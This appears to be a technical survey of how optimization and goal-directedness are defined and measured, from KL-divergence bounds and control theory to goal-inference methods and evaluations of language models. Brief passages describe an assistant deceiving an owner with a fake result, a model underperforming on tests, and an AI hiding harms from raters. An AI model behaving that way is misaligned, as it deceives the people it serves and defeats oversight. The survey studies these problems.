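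He replies that the reverse doesn't hold. If the knock always moves the marble to a random slot in its own row, leaving it in slot 3 or slot 4 leads to the same distribution over final slots. Someone can still want to leave it in slot 3 instead of slot 4, but no utility function over the final slot gives them a reason to, so distance does rule out some targets.

It also makes the exact boundary less important. Molecules in a person's hair bump into the air, and these collisions cross the boundary, but almost none of them affect next week's party. *The Telephone Theorem* shows that distant things interact only through a summary, usually a small one, and Wentworth uses this result to redefine actions and observations as the contents of that summary. It then makes little difference whether we draw the boundary around a driver or around the whole car.

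### Bits are lost on the way

Wentworth followed this picture with a theorem that the number of bits of optimization can't grow with distance. Let A be the optimizer's direct outputs, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the layers between A and the target. Q is the actual distribution, and R is a reference distribution that describes what would happen with some other outputs, such as random ones. The theorem assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it, and that it does so in the same way under Q and R. Only the optimizer's outputs differ. Then

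KL(Q(A)‖R(A)) ≥ KL(Q(M₁)‖R(M₁)) ≥ KL(Q(M₂)‖R(M₂)) ≥ …

Information theorists know this as the data-processing inequality for KL divergence. To prove it, take two neighboring layers, a and m, and split the divergence of the pair in two ways:

KL(Q(a,m)‖R(a,m)) = KL(Q(a)‖R(a)) + average of KL(Q(m|a)‖R(m|a))

KL(Q(a,m)‖R(a,m)) = KL(Q(m)‖R(m)) + average of KL(Q(a|m)‖R(a|m))

The last term in the first line is 0 because m depends on a in the same way under Q and R. The last term in the second line can't be negative, so the divergence at a is at least as large as the divergence at m. The same argument applies to every later step.

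For the marble, the shaking produces 2 bits. Suppose that afterwards there is a 50% chance that something knocks the marble into a random slot. Each bottom slot then has probability 5/32 and every other slot has 1/32, while an untouched marble is still equally likely to be anywhere. The divergence is now

(20/32) × log₂(5/2) + (12/32) × log₂(1/2) = 0.45 bits

The missing 1.55 bits are the last term in the second line of the proof. A second knock of the same kind leaves 0.12 bits, and a third leaves 0.03.

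A reader of the proof recognized in it a textbook form of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, falling divergence is equivalent to rising entropy. Since KL divergence doesn't depend on preferences, the remaining divergence would still have been 0.45 bits if the first machine had put the marble in the top row.

The count also includes only what this optimizer contributes. Suppose that after the knock, a second machine tips and shakes the box regardless of what happened before. The marble is then certain to end up in the bottom row, but it would end up there without the first machine too, so the first machine's bits fall to 0. The second machine's work is part of the environment, which is the same under Q and R.

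### Small outputs with large effects

One commenter checked the theorem against an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player has an hour to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once. That allows 36 million bits of input, so any event the player can guarantee must already have had a probability of at least 2^(−36,000,000). Wentworth confirmed that this interpretation is correct.

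Others objected that this takes random key presses as the reference, when a game that someone walks away from receives no input. If the reference is no input, pressing even one key has probability 0, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit. With random presses there is a limit, but one objector found it trivial, because any particular hour of input would come up by chance with probability 2^(−36,000,000) anyway.

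A commenter suggested using as the reference a player who acts on instinct without trying to achieve anything. In a crude version, each input is "on" one time in a thousand, independently of the others. A plan with exactly 20,000 presses at chosen moments then takes about 251,000 bits, and anything the plan is sure to cause has at least a 2^(−251,000) chance of happening with the aimless player. The same keystrokes therefore count as 36 million bits, 251,000 bits or infinitely many, depending on the reference. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline, now for the outputs instead of the outcome. Wentworth agreed with a comment that put the origin of the reference outside the scope of his current work and likened it to the question of where probabilities come from in statistical mechanics.

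Another commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. If the code is 100 characters long and each character is one of 64 symbols, it contains only 600 bits. Wentworth agreed that this is a small amount of optimization, but replied that the sender would need to send more bits to also choose the superintelligence's goal. In a world with such a server, random typing would have at least a 2^(−600) chance of starting the superintelligence.

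This reply is correct, but it implies that bits don't measure how much a distant event matters. The theorem limits how finely an optimizer can select among distant outcomes. A coarse selection, such as whether the superintelligence exists at all, can still have enormous effects. A small output therefore doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless.

### What observation adds

A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* objected that its one-way chain from outputs to target leaves out the long loops in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Wentworth agreed that a model of agency should include these loops. Observation also violates an assumption of the theorem.

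A smaller box has one slot above another and a lever that turns the box over. The marble is equally likely to start in either slot. If someone pulls the lever always, never or at random without seeing the marble, it is still equally likely to end up in either slot. If they look first and pull the lever only when the marble is in the upper slot, it always ends up in the lower one.

Compared with someone who tosses a coin to decide, this person produces 0 bits of optimization at the lever, because both pull it half the time, but 1 bit at the marble's final slot. The theorem doesn't apply here because the lever's position is related to the final slot in one case and not in the other. It does apply if we treat the lever and the marble's starting slot together as the first layer. For the person who looks, the joint distribution of these two already differs from the coin-tosser's by 1 bit.

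In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that observing N bits adds at most N bits of optimization. To define bits of optimization, he imagined giving the system a random goal G. The system sees an observation O and chooses an action A, and an outcome Y follows from A and O. With the best possible policy, the number of bits of optimization is the mutual information I(G;Y), which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. In the two-slot box, if G is "upper" or "lower", a system that can't see the marble scores 0 bits and one that can scores 1.

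The conjecture is false. Suppose the action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it averages about a billionth of a bit. A system that sees the password gets about a million bits, so observing 50 bits adds almost a million.

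A one-bit password also works. A system that can't see the password gets an N-bit message through half the time, which gives about N/2 bits of optimization, and seeing the password adds roughly another N/2. Since N can be arbitrarily large, one bit of observation can add arbitrarily many bits of optimization.

The outcome still can't contain more information about the goal than the system put into its action, so I(G;Y) is at most the entropy of A. The password opens the channel, but the system has to supply the million bits itself. The example also depends on the environment already containing a lock that responds to this password. Many environments contain locks, such as doors that open with house keys, so the counterexample is not just a curiosity.

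### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had proved a bound of the kind Wentworth was looking for in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), although they measured success differently. A system starts in a random state X, a controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a state X′. The probabilities of X′ given X and C are fixed. The controller succeeds to the extent that it lowers the system's entropy:

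ΔH = H(X) − H(X′)

A controller is blind if its action is independent of X, as with a hand brake, and sighted if the two are related. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. The theorem says that

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;C)

so a controller that reduces entropy by more than B must have actions that carry at least ΔH − B bits of information about the starting state.

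The proof in their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, rests on one observation. Consider only the occasions when a sighted controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions the starting state has some distribution P(x|c), and the controller does just what a blind controller that always chose c would do. It therefore reduces entropy by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives

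H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B

Knowing C can't raise the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Substituting this and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|C) = B + I(X;C)

Touchette and Lloyd use the two-slot box as an example, with a bit in place of the marble and a logic gate in place of the lever. Pulling the lever only moves the marble to the other slot, so no blind controller can reduce the entropy, and B = 0. A controller that sees the marble reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, and its action carries 1 bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the marble ends up in the wrong slot equally often. The final entropy is 0.47 bits, and the reduction and the information are both 0.53 bits.

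In the 16-slot box, by contrast, tipping and shaking reduces the marble's entropy from 4 bits to 2 without anyone looking at the marble. If this is the only available action, B is 2 bits, and the theorem doesn't require any information.

Sometimes B is negative. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow at every step, whichever action the controller takes. If the best action adds 1 bit of entropy per step, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit of information per step just to stop the entropy from rising. The theorem is most informative here, because no blind controller can keep the entropy from rising in such a system.

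Researchers in agent foundations took up the theorem in December 2025. *Proof Explained* works through an example in which the state and the action are both strings of five bits. If they match, the state becomes 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. Here B is 1 bit, which a blind controller achieves by always choosing 11111 when the state is equally likely to be 11111 or 00000.

Now suppose a controller sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last one is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, it reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem implies that its actions carry at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, although they carry 4. If we test the same controller only on strings that end in 1, it always guesses right and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, so the bound improves to 3 bits.

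### Whether optimizers need models

Touchette and Lloyd describe feedback control as essentially a "zero sum game", in which each bit gathered lowers entropy by at most one bit more than control without it. The password example is consistent with this limit because B is the best result a blind controller can get from any starting distribution, including ones that are easy to control blind.

Suppose a safe has a random 50-bit combination, and opening it wipes a memory that holds a million random bits. A controller that sees the combination lowers the entropy by a million bits, while one that guesses barely lowers it. The theorem allows this because B includes the case where the combination is always the same, and a blind controller can then wipe the memory too. *Proof Explained* warns that the inequality becomes false if one compares the two controllers on the same starting distribution, which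 is the comparison most people would want to make.

The theorem also doesn't account for preferences. Replacing entropy with utility would include them, but it would make the information term useless. In the two-slot box, suppose the lower slot is worth 1 and the upper slot 0. If the marble is equally likely to start in either slot, a controller that sees it raises expected utility from ½ to 1. A blind controller that always pulls the lever gains more, from 0 to 1, if the marble always starts in the upper slot. In general, some pair of a starting state and an action gives the largest gain, and a blind controller can achieve that gain if the system always starts in that state. No sighted controller can do better, so we can never infer from the size of a controller's gain that it has any information.

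One can still derive limits in particular cases when the starting distribution is held fixed. If the marble is equally likely to start in either slot, leaving it in the lower slot 90% of the time takes at least 0.53 bits of information, the amount the noisy sensor provided. A research fellow at Dovetail proved a more general bound in 2026 for controllers that steer toward a chosen distribution, though a correction term weakens it.

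Even where the original theorem applies, mutual information is much less than what people usually mean by a model. In the five-bit example, a controller could see the whole string and always choose the string with every bit flipped. Its actions would carry all 5 bits about the state, but they would never match it and would achieve nothing. To do better, the controller needs actions that suit how the environment works, and *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about this kind of knowledge as future work.

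The result still supports a modest version of the claim that optimizers need models. If a trained network lowers the entropy of its surroundings by more than B, its actions must carry information about the state of those surroundings, and so must whatever inside the network produces the actions. The theorem doesn't show where in the network that information is, or what the network uses it for. For example, a controller needs the same 1 bit whether it always leaves the marble in the upper slot or always leaves it in the lower one.

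## A goal that best explains behaviour (agents and devices, goal-directedness measures)

Anyone who watches the two-slot box for a few rounds can tell whether its controller is aiming for the upper or lower slot by asking which goal would have led them to expect what they saw. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this practice the intentional stance and based an account of goals on it. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what its supposed beliefs and desires recommend. On Dennett's account, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. The main alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

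*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

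On this view, the optimization target X is part of an observer's explanation of a system's behaviour. X is usually a utility function, and it doesn't have to be given in advance, because the observer can search a set of candidates for the one that predicts the behaviour best. The observer also needs a rule for how a system with a given goal would behave, and a rival explanation that the goal-based one must outperform. The formal versions differ mostly in which rule and which rival explanation they use.

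### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into hypotheses and compare them by Bayes' rule. A device is a rule that gives probabilities for the system's next move, based on what it has observed and done so far. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually makes the best move for that goal. Let M_d be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average over all agents. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, then

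P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this in a grid world where a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. There are only four goals, one for each balloon, and an agent may make mistakes at some unknown rate.

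A small example shows how a few possible goals can explain behaviour better than many possible devices. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor toward the red balloon. Under the device hypothesis, the system's response to an empty cell is unknown beforehand, so the first move has probability 1/4. The probabilities of the later moves rise from 2/5 to 10/13 as the pattern becomes clear, and all ten moves together have probability 1/286. Under the agent hypothesis, the prior probability that the red balloon is the goal is 1/4, and ten correct moves in a row have probability 1/11 when the error rate is unknown. Multiplying these gives 1/44, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. Corners along the way would raise these odds, because the device's response to each new situation is also unknown beforehand, while the goal already implies the turn.

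The table gives results for five of their trajectories, converted to the number of bits needed to encode the moves under each hypothesis. Fewer bits mean a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
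| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

These classifications mostly match what people would say. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach. The route that changes target counts as an agent's only because that version of the agent hypothesis allows goals to change. With a fixed goal, the moves take 132.9 bits, and the device hypothesis is more probable. The random walk is a more awkward case because both hypotheses do worse than chance, which would encode its 100 moves in 200 bits, at 2 bits each. Bayes' rule still gives a 92% probability of a device because the calculation compares only these two hypotheses.

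The result also depends on which devices the observer includes. A ball rolling down the same corridor would get the same odds of 6.5 to 1 in favor of an agent. If the observer knows about balls and gives "keeps rolling the same way" a tenth of the device hypothesis's weight, the odds become about 4.5 to 1 in favor of a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and therefore call their definition relative.

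Including every computable device and giving shorter programs higher probability doesn't remove the choice. One of those devices is a planning program with a goal written into it, and it behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed the number of bits needed to describe the planner, however long we observe. Penalizing slow programs helps, but almost everything may then look like an agent if the agent hypothesis isn't also penalized for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest balancing this by counting the length of each goal twice, which works as a fix but has no deeper justification.

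*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. If a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, its behavior is already so short to describe that describing it by a goal can't make it shorter. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so a method that considers only what the rock does may wrongly classify it as an agent.

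### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the device hypothesis with random choice and measure how much better a goal predicts. A goal alone doesn't determine how competently a system pursues it, so for each utility function they consider every achievable level of success. At each level they take the policy that achieves that expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this maximum-entropy policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann optimizer:

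π_β(d|s) = e^(β·u(d,s)) / Σ e^(β·u(d′,s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, and u(d,s) is the expected utility of that choice. A β of 0 means random choice, and a large β means reliable success. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best. With n options and logarithms in base 2, it is

MEG(π) = max over β of the average under π of log₂ [n · π_β(d|s)]

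In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best β also gives 80%, so the score is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) = 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that ignores it scores 0. If the mouse goes toward it 90% of the time, the score is 0.53 bits, the same as the information carried by the actions of the controller whose sensor was wrong 10% of the time.

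Multiplying all utilities by 10 doesn't change the result, because the best β shrinks by the same factor. This avoids the problem of arbitrary scale that affected Wentworth's saving in description length.

The measure also favors narrow goals. Suppose a controller always tilts the motorized box toward the bottom. From the 12 upper slots, only that tilt brings the marble to the bottom row, so the goal "bottom row" predicts the tilt exactly and gains 2 bits over a random guess. From the bottom slots, three of the four tilts work equally well, so the gain is only log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. Averaged over all slots, the goal scores 1.60 bits. The goal "anywhere but the top row" fits the same controller but scores only 0.81 bits, because from most slots three tilts would achieve it.

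When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues choose a target variable and search for the utility function over it that gives the highest score. They prove that the score is 0 for any variable the system can't affect. They also prove, in a result that resembles Wentworth's theorem about distance, that if a system can influence next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the distant result occurs.

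The experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top, where wind sometimes blows the agent one square farther toward the edge. The first experiment tested policies that act at random a set fraction of the time. As that fraction rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 3.5 bits to about 0.01. The score for the best utility function found by a small neural network fell from 37.7 bits to 0.13. A measure of goal-directedness should fall as behaviour becomes more random, but the gap between 3.5 and 37.7 bits shows that the utility function that best explains a policy can be quite different from the reward the policy was meant to earn.

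The second experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 54.5 bits to 30.9 and then 24.2, then rose to 27.3. The score with a learned utility function stayed between 46 and 51 bits. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as sensible, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of deliberate optimization. However, the measure can also attribute a narrower goal to a system than the system has.

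They acknowledge other limits. The score depends heavily on the chosen variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, which is the trivial-target objection again, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. If an observer leaves out the variable that a system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation in realistic cases. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

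### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares on slippery ice. It chooses left or right (D), which affects the square it ends up on (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

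D → X → U

The mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter can change the rules that connect the variables and give the mouse enough rounds to learn about the change. The mouse switches to choosing left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice makes it slip the wrong way 75% of the time. The experimenter records these two results as arrows to the rule for D, one from the rule for U and one from the rule for X.

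Two more experiments distinguish ends from means. In the first, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it had been adapting for the sake of its choice's effects. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility. The optimization target here is a numerical variable that the agent tries to make large.

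Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right labels under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes. The labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility. It also labels a human and a robot working toward the same goal as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

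A river bed also seems to pass the test. After a rockfall, the water takes a different course, and erosion moves the channel there. If pumps carried the water regardless of the channel's shape, erosion would no longer respond to the rocks. So the test excludes the rock in the pipe but may include a system that many people wouldn't call an agent.

### Whether gradient descent is the agent

Under this test, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a reinforcement learning policy as an agent after training, but they do count the training process. They consider this odd result an insight, because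 simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Gradient descent is arguably not an agent. It adjusts each parameter in a network according to the local slope, so we can predict its next step without knowing where the process will end. In this respect it resembles the rolling ball that Yudkowsky contrasts with the chess program Stockfish. Altair also treats it as optimization that doesn't require an agent. But someone who knows only the training task can often predict what the trained network will do without following any of the training steps, which is the kind of prediction the intentional stance is supposed to provide.

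The test's result for the trained network is harder to accept. The controller for the motorized box works by search and so contains an explicit goal, but it doesn't count as an agent because it keeps its old predictions and fails if someone rewires the motor so that "left" tilts the box right. Yet this is exactly the kind of system that someone looking for inner optimizers would want to find. A language model's weights are also usually fixed after training, but the model may choose differently if a user tells it in the prompt that two controls have been swapped, so it can pass the test without retraining.

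MacDermott and colleagues trace part of the problem to the distinction between ordinary variables and the rules that connect them. In their mouse example, the cheese's location is an ordinary variable that the mouse sees, but one can redraw the same situation with the location as a rule that somebody sets in advance. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the second drawing but not in the first, although the causal structure is the same, whereas MEG gives both the same score. Whether the agent is the network or its training therefore depends partly on which facts the modeler treats as fixed during a round. Kenton's approach has the advantage of testing what happens when circumstances change, which an ordinary MEG score doesn't do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two by calculating MEG after interventions.

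### Many goals for one behavior

All these methods assume something about how well a system pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases and maps a reward function to a policy. An observer sees the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R.

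No amount of observed behaviour is enough to identify a goal. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that returns the policy whatever the reward. The controller that always tilts the box toward the bottom could be a competent planner whose goal is to get the marble low. It could also be a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal of getting the marble high, or one that would tilt the box the same way whatever its goal. Or its only goal could be to tilt the box toward the bottom. All four explanations predict the same tilt from every slot.

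Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the strange pairs of planner and reward, though it did rule out the exact string of coin flips in Yudkowsky's argument. A short program can turn any pair into a policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn a policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for following that policy. The strange pairs are therefore never much longer to describe than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds only a few symbols, so a planner that competently maximizes a reward for a low marble is about as simple as its mirror image, which minimizes a reward for a high one.

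A realistic account of a human is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted must include the size of this bias in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim about length with examples, not a proof. Their result about simplicity also depends on the programming language. A language could be invented in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they argue that no reasonable language would work this way.

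This matters for a machine that tries to help people by inferring what they want. An assistant that chose the mirror-image explanation would carry the marble to the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

They respond by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that nobody could learn from behavior alone. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The three formal methods contain such assumptions too. Orseau's agents usually make the best move, MacDermott's succeed more or less reliably by a fixed formula, and Kenton's always choose optimally. In its basic form, MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding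 it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the full 1 bit for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

Another reply is to intervene on the environment, for example by repainting the box to distinguish "low" from "red". Under strong assumptions, including that the agent is perfectly rational, someone who can design enough environments can identify the agent's goal up to its scale. But intervening can't distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, because both imply the same behaviour in every environment.

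The mirror-image explanation, that something aims at the opposite of X and fails, seems a small problem for the ordinary phrase "optimized for X". Nobody takes a key that opens its lock for a failed attempt to keep the door shut, and it is easy to state a rule that counts success as evidence of aiming at success. It is much harder to say whether a departure from the goal is a mistake or a sign that the goal was slightly different.

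### Looking for a model inside a bacterium

Wentworth tried to find an agent's model in the equations for a living thing. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It is so small that its measurements of nearby sugar are very noisy, so it has to track the trend over time. Molecules on its surface respond to sugar and slowly return to their usual state if the level stays constant, so their state shows whether the concentration is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming until the concentration falls, then stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

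Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information, maintains a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. Their equations, however, describe only how quantities of molecules change, and Wentworth knows of no way to recover the goals and models from them. *The Plan* reports his attempt to do so for naive Bayes, a very simple kind of model in which one hidden cause produces several otherwise unrelated observations. He looked for a way to map such a model onto equations that researchers had developed from data on how *E. coli* moves toward chemicals. The mapping required only linear equations, which made the test practical, but the problem was extremely unstable numerically, meaning that tiny changes in the numbers could produce completely different answers.

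As *The Plan* explains, Wentworth concluded that his definition left the mapping badly underspecified. People who see an agent in the bacterium rely on constraints that the definition omitted, possibly including a requirement that the variables in an agent's model correspond to real things. This was a single test with a deliberately simple model, so it doesn't rule out a better-defined agent in the bacterium. It does show that looking inside a system doesn't automatically solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in its behavior, because an observer who knows every equation still needs to know what would count as a goal or a model.

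### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers who test language models usually avoid the search for a goal by supplying one in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities for such a goal. The target is a utility function over outcomes, which they call the return R, and the baseline is a policy that acts at random:

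GD = (E[R] − E[R at random]) / (E[R with full use of abilities] − E[R at random])

This resembles the measure that divides a gain in expected utility by the largest possible gain, except that it divides by the largest gain this particular model could achieve. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

Their tasks use three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10%. It can measure each block any number of times. The researchers test its measuring ability separately by asking it only to estimate a block's height, then simulate which blocks it would pick with errors of that size. With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the tallest pair makes 17. If the simulated towers average 16.8 centimeters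 but the model's actual towers average 16.2, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67. Other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and random errors in the model's moves.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models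 when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but still left it well short of full goal-directedness.

The score measures how much of its ability a model uses for the stated goal, but not what it uses the rest for. A model that stops measuring early may be careless, or training may have given it a competing preference for short answers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such a model to people, who also weigh a task against the effort it takes. The method also relies on the model trying about as hard as it can on the small tasks. If it holds back there as well, the method underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness.

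Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use a simpler target, a set containing one state. They put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds that it could see in full and told it to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes, with 100 attempts for each combination of size and density. The model's moves were less often optimal in larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

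When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key, although some would have done so by chance. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it took the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those attempts, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

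A utility function that gives keys a little value would predict this behavior better than one that values only the goal square. By Dennett's standard, that is a reason to say that keys are part of the model's goal. But its only goal could equally be the goal square, and it could plan badly when a key is in view because keys usually matter in games. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity between an unusual goal and an imperfect planner. Telling the model that keys are useless might help distinguish the two. If it then ignored them, a planning error would be the more natural explanation.

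Arghal and colleagues doubt that behavior alone can settle such questions, partly because a system with a bad goal might behave well whenever that served its purpose. They cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that goal inferences from behavior are strictly limited when an agent's picture of the world is inaccurate. They therefore trained small decoders, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. An observer can use the map to check whether a move made sense given where the model took the goal to be, and so distinguish some planning errors from errors about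 the world. The map doesn't show how much the model values a key, because a system has to represent obstacles and tools as well as goals.

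## A concept in the agent's model of the world (the pointers problem and natural latents)

Suppose someone wants the pear tree in their garden to be healthy. "The tree's health" is a concept in their model of the world, much as the goal square is a position on the map that probes found inside GPT-OSS-20B, but they want the real tree to do well. Their wish isn't about the positions of particles, since people wanted healthy trees long before anyone knew about atoms. Nor is it a wish to believe that the tree is healthy, because dyeing the leaves green could produce that belief without helping the tree.

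Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an agent that maximizes expected utility using a causal model of the world. The person's eyes receive only light, from which the person infers the trees, cars and other people in the model. These are latent variables, and human values are mostly about them. The optimization target X is therefore a utility function with the signature latent variables → number. For the tree, let H be 1 if it is healthy and 0 if it isn't, and let u(H) = H.

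When choosing an action a, the person can only maximize an estimate:

E[u(H) | observations, do(a)]

An assistant that maximizes the person's estimate can do harm. Suppose the tree has a 50% chance of being sick, and sick trees have brown leaves. The assistant can treat the roots, which cures a sick tree 60% of the time, or dye the leaves green. Treatment raises the chance that the tree is healthy from 50% to 80%, and an owner who looks at the leaves afterwards will be 80% confident, on average, that it is healthy. If the assistant dyes the leaves instead, the chance stays at 50%, but an unsuspecting owner becomes certain that the tree is healthy.

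In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves, but they can't object to killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that they prefer killings that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

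Watching what people do doesn't reveal these values either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so even a perfectly rational person's choices don't determine this part of their utility function.

### Replacing the model with a better one

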